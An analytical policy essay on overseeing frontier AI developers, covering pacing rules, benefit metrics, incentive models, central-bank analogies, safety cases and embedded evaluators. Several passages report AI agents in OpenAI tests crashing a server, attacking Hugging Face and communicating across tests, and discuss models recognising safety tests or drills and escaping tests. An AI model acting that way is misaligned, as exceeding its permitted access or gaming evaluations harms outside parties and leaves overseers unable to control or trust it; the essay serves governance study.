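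### Fourteen days

Under new limits it set itself in November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

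Days are easy to count, and an evaluator with access to the company's logs could check who had used the model. But the company could train a model slightly longer and use an unfinished version in the meantime, or decide that a new model did not advance the frontier. Researchers could also keep using the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the rule hopelessly inadequate. If it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes, the rule would add at most 84 days.

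Anthropic also announced a delay of at least six weeks, but news reports disagreed about what it was delaying. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to the model's release, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in general releases. Parekh wrote that the company was delaying *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of building a model. A rule requiring a delay is easy to check only if everyone knows which activities it forbids, and the difference matters because a company that delays only the release can keep using the model internally, where it may be most dangerous.

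### Europe's measurable tiers

The European Union's code of practice is meant to make companies' thresholds more precise. For each serious risk, a developer that signs the code must define "measurable" *risk tiers* based on a model's capabilities, and it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer may use other criteria. It must also explain how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, leave a margin for error, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.

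This improves on a private promise because the EU's AI Office receives the developer's framework and can challenge it. An assessor can also tell whether a tier describes something a test could detect. But the code leaves the developer to choose the tiers, so a tier can be measurable and still too high. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the choice of criteria also determines how people measure success or failure.

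A measurable tier can also be hard to apply. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Within six weeks, the company had to clarify that this meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Testers would still have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without the model. Two weeks before adopting version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older version of this threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

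### Who should be able to change the rules

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The chief executive, the officer and the board all belong to the company that the policy binds. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow. Anthropic mostly agrees with the objection. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation on testing, outside evaluators and speed limits.

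The same reasoning counts against letting an AGI project's board rewrite its own rules, as it could in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, where the board sets the risk thresholds. But a legislature would be too slow to do all the rewriting, because tests go out of date within months and somebody has to be able to correct a bad deadline. The power should probably go to a technical regulator that is separate from both the board and the ministers who want faster progress. The legislature would set the aims and the limits within which the regulator may act.

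The board could be allowed to tighten a rule at once but required to get the regulator's consent to loosen it. Any loosening should be public, as changes to New Zealand's inflation target were, and should not apply to a model already in training. Otherwise the project could ask to raise a threshold just as its new model approached it. H.R. 5018's 48-hour deadline for explanations would be reasonable to copy for emergencies.

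A board that spends the required share on safety and runs every test on time should still have to answer for ignoring a danger that the rules missed. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with the law, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The penalty for breaking a rule should depend on how much harm a mistaken rule would do. Walsh advises giving little weight to a rule designed around one model of the economy, because the model may be wrong. This is good advice for spending shares and test schedules, where a public explanation for breaking the rule is usually enough. A threshold that triggers a pause needs stricter enforcement, because setting it too low would delay the project by some weeks or months, but ignoring a correct one may do irreversible damage. The project should therefore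 have to stop when it reaches the threshold, and the regulator, not the board, should decide when it may start again.

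## Measuring benefit, and the danger of measuring only benefit

The benefit mandate requires somebody to ask what good the next model would do, which a regulator who stops a project at a capability threshold doesn't have to ask. Benefit looks easier to measure than safety, because gains from AI should show up in things people already count, such as incomes and lives saved. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a legal duty to pursue a public benefit, so their reports are a fair test of how much progress anyone has made in measuring it.

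### "All of humanity" as a legal aim

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has shared this mission with the company it controls, a public benefit corporation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its own directors owe legal duties to the mission and the public. Humanity can't appear in court, so the Delaware Attorney General (2025) represents it.

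Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. This removes shareholders' interests from the decision but leaves the conflict between safety and benefit, because the mission is also to benefit people. A director who believed that an early release would speed up cures could vote for it on the basis of the mission alone.

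OpenAI's earlier wording gave that director less room. In its 2022 tax filing, according to The Fletcher School, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI has since dropped "safely". The change may have little legal effect, since the memorandum preserves the mission in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including safe development. But the memorandum doesn't define benefit or specify how much is enough.

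### What the companies have to report

At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore both chooses the standards and judges the company by them. The company need not publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

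In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue an AGI company that neglected its public mission, but in Delaware they would have to buy enough shares first. Anthropic accepts that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest without making them directly accountable to the public.

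OpenAI has gone beyond the statute's requirements by promising fully public reports, at least annually, that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This wording doesn't obviously allow for a year without progress. In September 2026, with the first report nearly due, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, listed eight topics the report should cover. All eight concern who controls the company and how, such as when the safety committee had used its powers and what staff it had, and the list doesn't include a figure for how much humanity has gained.

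Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, sets out the company's own five-part definition of success. The first two parts concern safety (solving its technical problems and making safe practice universal), and the other three are stronger democracies, prosperity, and benefits that reach everyone.

Much of the evidence consists of examples. Security teams used Anthropic's model Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are useful achievements, but a reader would also need to know how many of the flaws have been fixed and how many other flaws attackers have found with similar tools.

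One example comes closer to measuring a real outcome. In Burkina Faso, an aid team had Claude turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762, or less than 30%, had given birth with a health worker present. A legislature could track that percentage from year to year. If it rose, however, new midwives and better roads might explain more of the increase than the software does.

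Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is harsher, and concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all put financial interest first when it conflicts with public benefit. A list of beneficial actions that were also profitable can't settle that disagreement.

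### Candidate figures for benefit

Use is the easiest thing to count. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users and 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, the company's programming agent. A project knows which users are its own, so attribution is simple. But people also use things that harm them, and a project with no competitor could gain users however badly it treated them. In a head count, a student who has a model write an essay also counts as much as a chemist who uses one to find a drug.

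The number of users could be a misleading measure of benefit. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Keeping that promise might be the best thing OpenAI ever did for humanity, even though it would probably lose most of its users.

Real income, which is income adjusted for changes in prices, is much closer to what people mean by being better off, and statistics offices already publish it. But a dominant project would affect every country at once, leaving none for comparison. Suppose the project instead released a model a year early in half of a country's regions, and incomes then rose by 5% in those regions and 3% in the rest. The 2-point difference could overstate the model's benefit, because firms in the early regions may have taken customers from firms elsewhere. If incomes would otherwise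 have risen by 4% in every region, and the two halves started with the same total income, the model only moved income from one half to the other.

Somebody also has to decide how much each person's income gain counts. If statisticians add up dollars, a 1% rise for a person on $100,000 counts as much as a doubling for a person on $1,000. If they average percentages, the doubling counts a hundred times as much. Consumer price indexes give more weight to the rich, because their weights usually come from total spending, so a household that spends ten times as much has ten times the influence. This matters little for inflation when most prices rise together, but the gains from AI could be far less even.

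Measures of distribution require the same choice. Forethought would reserve 10% of its proposed project's equity for countries that agree to stop training frontier models, half in equal shares per country and half by population. If 100 countries with 5 billion people in total qualified, a country of 500,000 people would get about 0.05% of the project and a country of 1 billion about 1.05%. Per person, the smaller country's share would be nearly 100 times as large. Whether that is fair depends on whether the legislature wants equality between countries or between people.

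The inequality index that Bostrom uses to compare ownership plans has a different weakness, because it doesn't measure the size of the gains. If the board wasted half of everybody's share, the index would stay the same. It also measures only ownership, and Bostrom points out that taxes would spread the profits well beyond the shareholders.

Almost everyone recognises better health as a benefit, and the OpenAI Foundation has made curing diseases one of its three initial priorities. But a new drug often takes a decade or more from discovery to approval, by which time the board that deserves the credit will have left. National life expectancy also depends on smoking, diet and epidemics, so an AGI project's effect on it would be hard to isolate. A trial that gave a diagnostic model to a randomly chosen half of a group of clinics would produce a trustworthy figure, but only for that model in similar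 clinics.

Health economists at least have a respectable way to set weights. They count *quality-adjusted life years*, in which four extra years at three quarters of full health count as three. The weights usually come from surveys of the general public, so the organization being assessed doesn't choose them.

An auditor could determine how much money the project pays into public funds. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, if stockholders approved, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the commitment doesn't yet transfer money to anyone else. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. A 10% rise in the share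 price would add about $20 billion to that figure, even if no patient or unemployed worker had received anything.

Such funds also reward growth. If Anthropic became two and a quarter times as valuable, its fund could hold 9% of the company instead of 5%, and would be worth about four times as much. A board judged by the size of the fund would have a stronger reason than the shareholders to make the company grow.

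### Holmström and Milgrom's two tasks

These figures are flawed, but a legislature could have several of them every year, and it has nothing as solid for safety. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs that can be only partly measured in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

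In a simplified version of the model, a board divides its effort between benefit, $b$, and safety, $s$. Effort includes computing power and staff as well as the members' own attention. It costs the board

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 + c\,b\,s,$$

where $c$ shows how strongly the two tasks compete. If $c$ is positive, more work on one task makes extra work on the other more costly.

The board cares about both tasks for their own sake, and values each unit of effort on them at $m_b$ and $m_s$. The legislature can measure benefit but not safety, so it adds a reward $\beta$ for each unit of benefit. The board keeps working on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

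$$b + c\,s = m_b + \beta, \qquad s + c\,b = m_s.$$

Solving the two equations for safety gives

$$s = \frac{m_s - c\,(m_b + \beta)}{1 - c^2}.$$

The reward appears with a minus sign. If the tasks compete, every increase in the reward for benefit reduces the effort that goes into safety. With $m_b = m_s = 3$ and $c = 0.5$, the results are:

| Reward for benefit | Effort on benefit | Effort on safety |
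|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

If a unit of safety is worth three units of benefit to the public, the total value falls from 8 to 7 and then to 6, but a legislator who could see only the middle column would think the scheme was working very well. The board cares as much about safety in the last row as in the first, but it has shifted its effort to work that is better rewarded.

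The model also gives the best size for the reward. If the public values a unit of benefit at $v_b$ and a unit of safety at $v_s$, it is

$$\beta^* = \frac{v_b - c\,v_s}{1 + r\sigma^2(1 - c^2)},$$

where $r$ is the board's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of luck in the measured benefit. With $c = 0.5$, the best reward is zero when safety is worth twice as much as benefit, and negative when it is worth more. The legislature would then want to discourage work on benefit, simply to free the board's time for safety.

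The result depends on the tasks competing. If the project had separate staff and computing power for safety, $c$ might be close to zero, and a reward for benefit would do no harm. If $c$ were negative, the reward would help. At $c = -0.5$, a reward of 1.5 raises safety effort from 6 to 7. The value of $c$ could be negative for work that makes a model more reliable, since customers want reliable models too. A negative value is less likely for a long testing delay.

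The problem also shrinks if the legislature finds a good measure of safety and rewards the board for both safety and benefit. Judging benefit over a long enough period would help too, because a catastrophe would wipe out the benefit. But boards serve short terms, and a board that neglected safety would probably leave office before any catastrophe, while its measured benefit was still high.

OpenAI's troubles in the summer of 2026 suggest that speed and safety compete in practice. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. A longer stop would have delayed the company. No benefit target caused this, and the staff may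 have misjudged the danger, but a board rewarded for quick results would have had another reason to resume the tests.

### Two goals at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve has a *dual mandate* of maximum employment and stable prices, and government statisticians publish figures on both every month. If the Fed brought down inflation by putting millions of people out of work, everyone would see the job losses. In the multitask model, this is the case where the legislature can observe both kinds of effort, at least roughly.

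Even so, the Fed doesn't treat the two goals equally. It aims for 2% inflation but sets no fixed number for employment, because it thinks the highest sustainable level changes over time and depends mainly on things other than monetary policy. The published unemployment rate still restrains the Fed, since critics can notice a jump from 4% to 8% without an official target.

The Fed's harder problem is that it has one main tool for two targets. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a policymaker generally needs at least as many tools as targets. Suppose each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point and raises unemployment by half a point, and the Fed aims for 2% inflation and 4% unemployment. In a boom with 4% inflation and 2% unemployment, raising the rate by 4 points achieves both aims. After an oil shock that leaves inflation at 4% and unemployment at 6%,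 the same increase brings inflation down to 2% but pushes unemployment up to 8%.

A second instrument helps only if it works differently from the first. If instruments $x_1$ and $x_2$ change the two targets by

$$y_1 = a_{11}x_1 + a_{12}x_2, \qquad y_2 = a_{21}x_1 + a_{22}x_2,$$

the policymaker can bring about any pair of changes as long as $a_{11}a_{22} \neq a_{12}a_{21}$. Alan Taylor cites Tinbergen in the speech that the Bank of England published, and describes how Britain applied the idea. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government wanted the Bank to guard against financial crises as well as inflation, and in 2013 it gave the new task to a separate Financial Policy Committee.

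An AGI project's board would probably have enough instruments. It could cut prices to widen access, for example, and tighten security to reduce danger. But Tinbergen's rule only shows whether a board could reach both targets, not whether it would want to. The rule also assumes that the policymaker can see how far away each target is.

### Dividing, ranking or weakening the incentives

Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure into one job and tasks that are hard to measure into another. One board could then be responsible for benefit, judged on figures and given strong incentives, while another was responsible for safety and paid a fixed salary. The safety board would need a veto, because the benefit board would have a strong incentive to proceed.

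OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee resembles such a board. It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, doesn't sit on the company's board. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models, so its power has had some effect. But there is little separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff.

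A board that answers only for safety also gains nothing by approving a model, so it may turn down good ones. Drug regulators face a similar complaint, because a harmful drug makes headlines, while the deaths of patients waiting for a good one usually don't. Some bias towards refusal is probably worth having when a model could cause a catastrophe. But anyone with the power to overrule the board has to weigh both goals, and will again have figures only for benefit.

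The legislature could instead keep one board and rank safety above benefit. The Bank of England has a similar ranking. It puts price stability first and supports the government's wider economic policy subject to that. A literal ranking would stop an AGI project altogether, because one more week of testing might always reduce the danger a little. The legislature would therefore have to define in law when a model was safe enough.

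If inspectors could hold safety effort at 2 in the example, a reward of 1.5 would raise effort on benefit from 2 to 3.5 with no loss of safety. But inspectors can only protect the work they can check, such as required tests, and the board would still have a reason to do less of the rest. It is hard, for example, to write a rule that makes people curious enough to investigate something odd. In May 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate tests were talking to one another, but the team didn't understand what this meant.

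The remaining option is to keep incentives weak on both goals. Board members would receive a flat salary and own no shares, and their reappointment wouldn't depend on the benefit figures. Holmström and Milgrom use their model to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work. In the example, effort stays at 2 on each task. This relies on members who care about the job, since a lazy board would face no penalty.

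Anthropic has built something like this into its ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and generally have the power to elect a majority of its directors. Former Fed chair Ben Bernanke has joined the trust. But the executives who run the company day to day own shares in it, although the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

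Weak incentives would also be hard to maintain if benefit were reported monthly. Ministers would praise a board whose figure was rising, and if Tucker is right that board members work for esteem, the praise would reward them. For an AGI project, the safest course is probably to combine a separate safety board with flat pay, and to publish only benefit figures that cover several years. The legislature could also take much of the benefit mandate away from the board by taxing the project and deciding itself how to spend the money. Voters could then judge politicians on how they divided the gains, and the board would have less reason to hurry.

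## Accountability for a goal that has no number

Most central banks have to keep the financial system stable as well as control inflation, so that one failing bank doesn't drag down the rest of the economy. This duty resembles an AGI project's safety mandate. Nobody has found a good single number for judging how well a central bank does it, so the methods legislatures use instead are a useful guide to what they could ask of an AGI project's board.

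### When success means that nothing happens

Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, argues that a central bank's independence is less secure in protecting financial stability than in setting interest rates. Governments face much the same temptation in both areas, since a government that wants sound banks may still relax the rules so that they lend more. But Bailey calls the delegation of financial stability "a less robust contract", because no single number measures the aim, it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends, and success comes "when nothing happens".

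Protecting financial stability also attracts more lobbying than setting interest rates. The interest rate is a single tool that affects everybody, whereas financial stability depends on many separate rules, each of which costs particular firms money. A bank can argue that any one rule is unnecessary, and it may be right, even though the rules are essential as a set. Bailey has noticed that the lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when regulators should be building defences against the next one.

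An AGI project's board could expect similar treatment. If it delayed a model, the people who wanted to use or sell the model would know what they had lost. Each required test would look unnecessary on its own, and every year without a catastrophe would make the tests look more excessive. The board would also have less evidence to defend its decisions, because economists can study dozens of banking crises, but there are no past AI catastrophes to study.

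In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for financial stability. The law bars it from pursuing stability in ways it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's contribution to growth. The Treasury sends the committee recommendations every year, and it has to respond publicly. The committee also publishes a record of its policy meetings and a twice-yearly report on financial stability, and its members give evidence to MPs.

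From all this, MPs can learn what worried the committee and what it did, but not whether it did enough. The committee has no numerical target, so there is no miss for the governor to explain in an open letter. MPs can't judge this from outside criticism either. In a later speech, Bailey said some critics think the Bank is too close to the financial industry while the industry thinks regulation has gone too far, but he accepted that criticism from both sides doesn't prove the Bank right.

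### Numbers for resilience

Regulators do have a partial number, which comes from *stress tests*. They imagine a severe recession and calculate what it would do to each bank's capital ratio. This is the money available to absorb losses divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with £12 billion of capital and £100 billion of weighted assets has a ratio of 12%. If the recession costs it £4 billion and makes its remaining assets riskier, so that they count as £110 billion, the ratio falls to 7.3%. The regulators compare this low point with a minimum they set beforehand. In the Bank of England's 2014 test, which imagined a 35% fall in house prices, the Co-operative Bank failed.

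A stress test shows how large a shock a bank could survive, so regulators don't have to know how likely the shock is. But the result is only as reliable as the scenario tested. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. In September 2022 the trouble in Britain came from pension funds, which bank stress tests did not cover. The funds had borrowed heavily against government bonds and had to sell them as prices fell, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the slide. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee later said such funds should be able to withstand a rise in bond yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

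Tucker argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that the public needs a standard of resilience that outsiders can monitor, and that elected politicians should at least approve it. Otherwise regulators decide for themselves how safe the financial system should be. Adrian Orr, who ran New Zealand's central bank from 2018 to 2025, wanted Parliament to go further and tell the bank, in numbers, how much risk of a crisis the public would tolerate. Without such an instruction, the central bank decided for itself in 2019 that commercial banks should hold enough capital to limit crises to about one in 200 years, and it raised its requirements steeply. In 2025, after Orr had left, the finance minister complained that the requirements were too strict, and the central bank reopened them. Parliament's approval might not have prevented that, but it would have helped the central bank defend its requirements.

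Even with Parliament's approval, nobody could have checked the figure against experience, because banking crises, like AI catastrophes, are too rare. If the true risk were four times as high, 30 years without a crisis would still be more likely than not. But an inspector can verify the capital ratio. A standard of resilience therefore works best when it describes what the system has to survive and leaves out the probability.

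A legislature could write a similar standard for an AGI project. It might require the project to withstand an employee who tries to copy a model's weights, or an agent that obtains a password it should not have. Inspectors would stage such an event without warning and record how long the staff took to notice it and shut down every affected copy of the model. If the legislature allowed one hour and the staff took five, the board would have missed a numerical target without anyone being harmed.

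Bailey has been looking for something comparably concrete in finance. He suggests defining financial stability mainly as the assured value of money in the bank, so that a pound in one person's account is always worth a pound in another's, though he leaves open whether this definition covers enough. Control over its own models would give an AGI project a similarly concrete goal, and drills would test that control directly. But drills would miss any danger the inspectors had not imagined, and a capable model might recognise a drill, as it might recognise a safety test.

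### Reasons, votes and forecasts

The least burdensome requirement is that the board publish its reasons and each member's vote. A legislator could then see whether the members had discussed a known danger and how far they disagreed. A five-to-four vote to release a model deserves more questions than a unanimous one. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes individual votes, while the Bank's Financial Policy Committee tries to reach a consensus, so MPs hear less about its disagreements.

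Publishing a committee's discussions changes what its members say. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced fewer disagreements afterwards. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later used software to compare what new and experienced members talked about. They found that newer members conformed more but also came better prepared, and judged that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity. An AGI project's board could reasonably publish votes and reasons immediately and transcripts some years later.

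A board can also write its reasons to suit a decision it has already made. It has less room to do this if it has to state beforehand what it expects to happen. Legislators could ask for probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a new monitoring system will be working by June, and score them by the average squared error:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that the board gives ten safety projects a 90% chance each of finishing on time, and six of them do. Its score is 0.33. An outside panel that gave each project a 60% chance scores 0.24, which is better because lower scores are better. The legislators would have learned that the board was overconfident about its own safety work.

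A good score on near-term questions would not show that the board understood catastrophic risk, since researchers found little relation between people's accuracy on such questions and their extinction forecasts. The board could also choose easy questions, so an outside panel should choose some of the questions.

The board should also say in advance what would make it stop. But it might choose a condition that will never be met, or drop the condition when keeping it would hurt the project, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A legislature can guard against useless conditions by asking outsiders how likely each one is to be met. A promise to halt training if agents escape from three tests in a quarter hardly constrains a board when every outsider puts the chance of that at less than 1%.

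### Safety cases

A safety case puts the board's argument in one place. It starts from a claim, such as "this model can't help an amateur build a biological weapon", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to explain why its platform is safe, because a general checklist may leave out whatever is unusual about that platform.

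In a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues group the possible arguments by their central claim. A developer might argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it even if it tried, or that it would not try. For very capable systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of an AI adviser that people have good reason to trust. The argument from incapacity is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models improve. The argument that a model would not try depends heavily on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

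A safety case is useful to a legislature mainly because a critic can point to the step that fails. But a long safety case is weaker than it looks. If it depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and the independent adviser had supported the work without checking it properly.

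Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the exercise as a formality. An AGI project's staff could do the same after five years without a disaster. Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to read. A legislature could go further and pay a separate team to write the best case that a model is unsafe. The board would have to answer both documents before it let the project proceed.

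### Evaluators inside the company

Somebody also has to check that the evidence in these documents is genuine. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the material and publish their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions, which it described as narrow.

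METR's first report under this arrangement estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, with some fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

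Because METR could read the private version of Anthropic's report, it found a gap between the company's public and private accounts that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company's own analysis justified. A legislature would want to know about this sort of gap at an AGI project.

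The public could not check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions may have been justified, but they leave readers having to trust METR instead of Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not deserve that trust, because it has few staff, shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses the social ties. METR did find the gap between the two versions of the August report, which is some evidence that it would not simply defer to Anthropic, but the objection that Anthropic can revoke its access is hard to answer.

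Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to make it fix them, and the findings were confidential. An evaluator inside an AGI project therefore needs to report to someone who can act, and needs a deadline after which an unresolved finding goes to the legislature.

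OpenAI announced in mid-November 2026 that it had made agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four groups are harder to influence than one, but their scopes may leave gaps, and a reader could mistake four narrow reports for a complete examination.

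The US government has encouraged this practice without requiring it. In a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. In January, a legislator could check whether each company had hired an auditor, but would learn nothing about safety from doing so.

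### Staff who disagree

The people best placed to notice a problem usually work for the project. On the night before the Challenger launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The official investigation found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' recommendation.

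An AGI project's staff therefore need a way to reach the board without going through their managers, and a way to reach the legislature without going through the board. The project could keep an anonymized register of formal objections and answers, and give legislators access to it. The number of objections would be a poor performance measure, because an empty register could mean either that staff had no objections or that they were afraid to raise them.

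OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a company is putting safety first. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

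Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise a legitimate concern and break a confidentiality rule in the same conversation. Outsiders don't have the messages, and the company conducted the investigation. Whoever was right, an employee at another company might hesitate before telling an evaluator something a manager would rather keep internal.

California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A law for an AGI project could cover those too, and could let an independent tribunal with access to the relevant messages rule on any dismissal of safety staff before it took effect. The project could suspend the employee's access to secrets during the review, so a real leaker would gain little from the delay.

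Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests another kind of protection, in which an outside standards body would license the safety officers who sign off on evaluations, much as professional bodies license actuaries and lawyers. An officer who lost a job would keep the licence and could use it elsewhere. The licence would help less if a single AGI project were the only employer for the work, although the regulator and the evaluators would presumably also be hiring.

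### What Congress would be able to check

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what AI models could do or whether companies kept their safety commitments. The letter, published by coalition member ARI (2026), asked for compulsory, independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

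| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |

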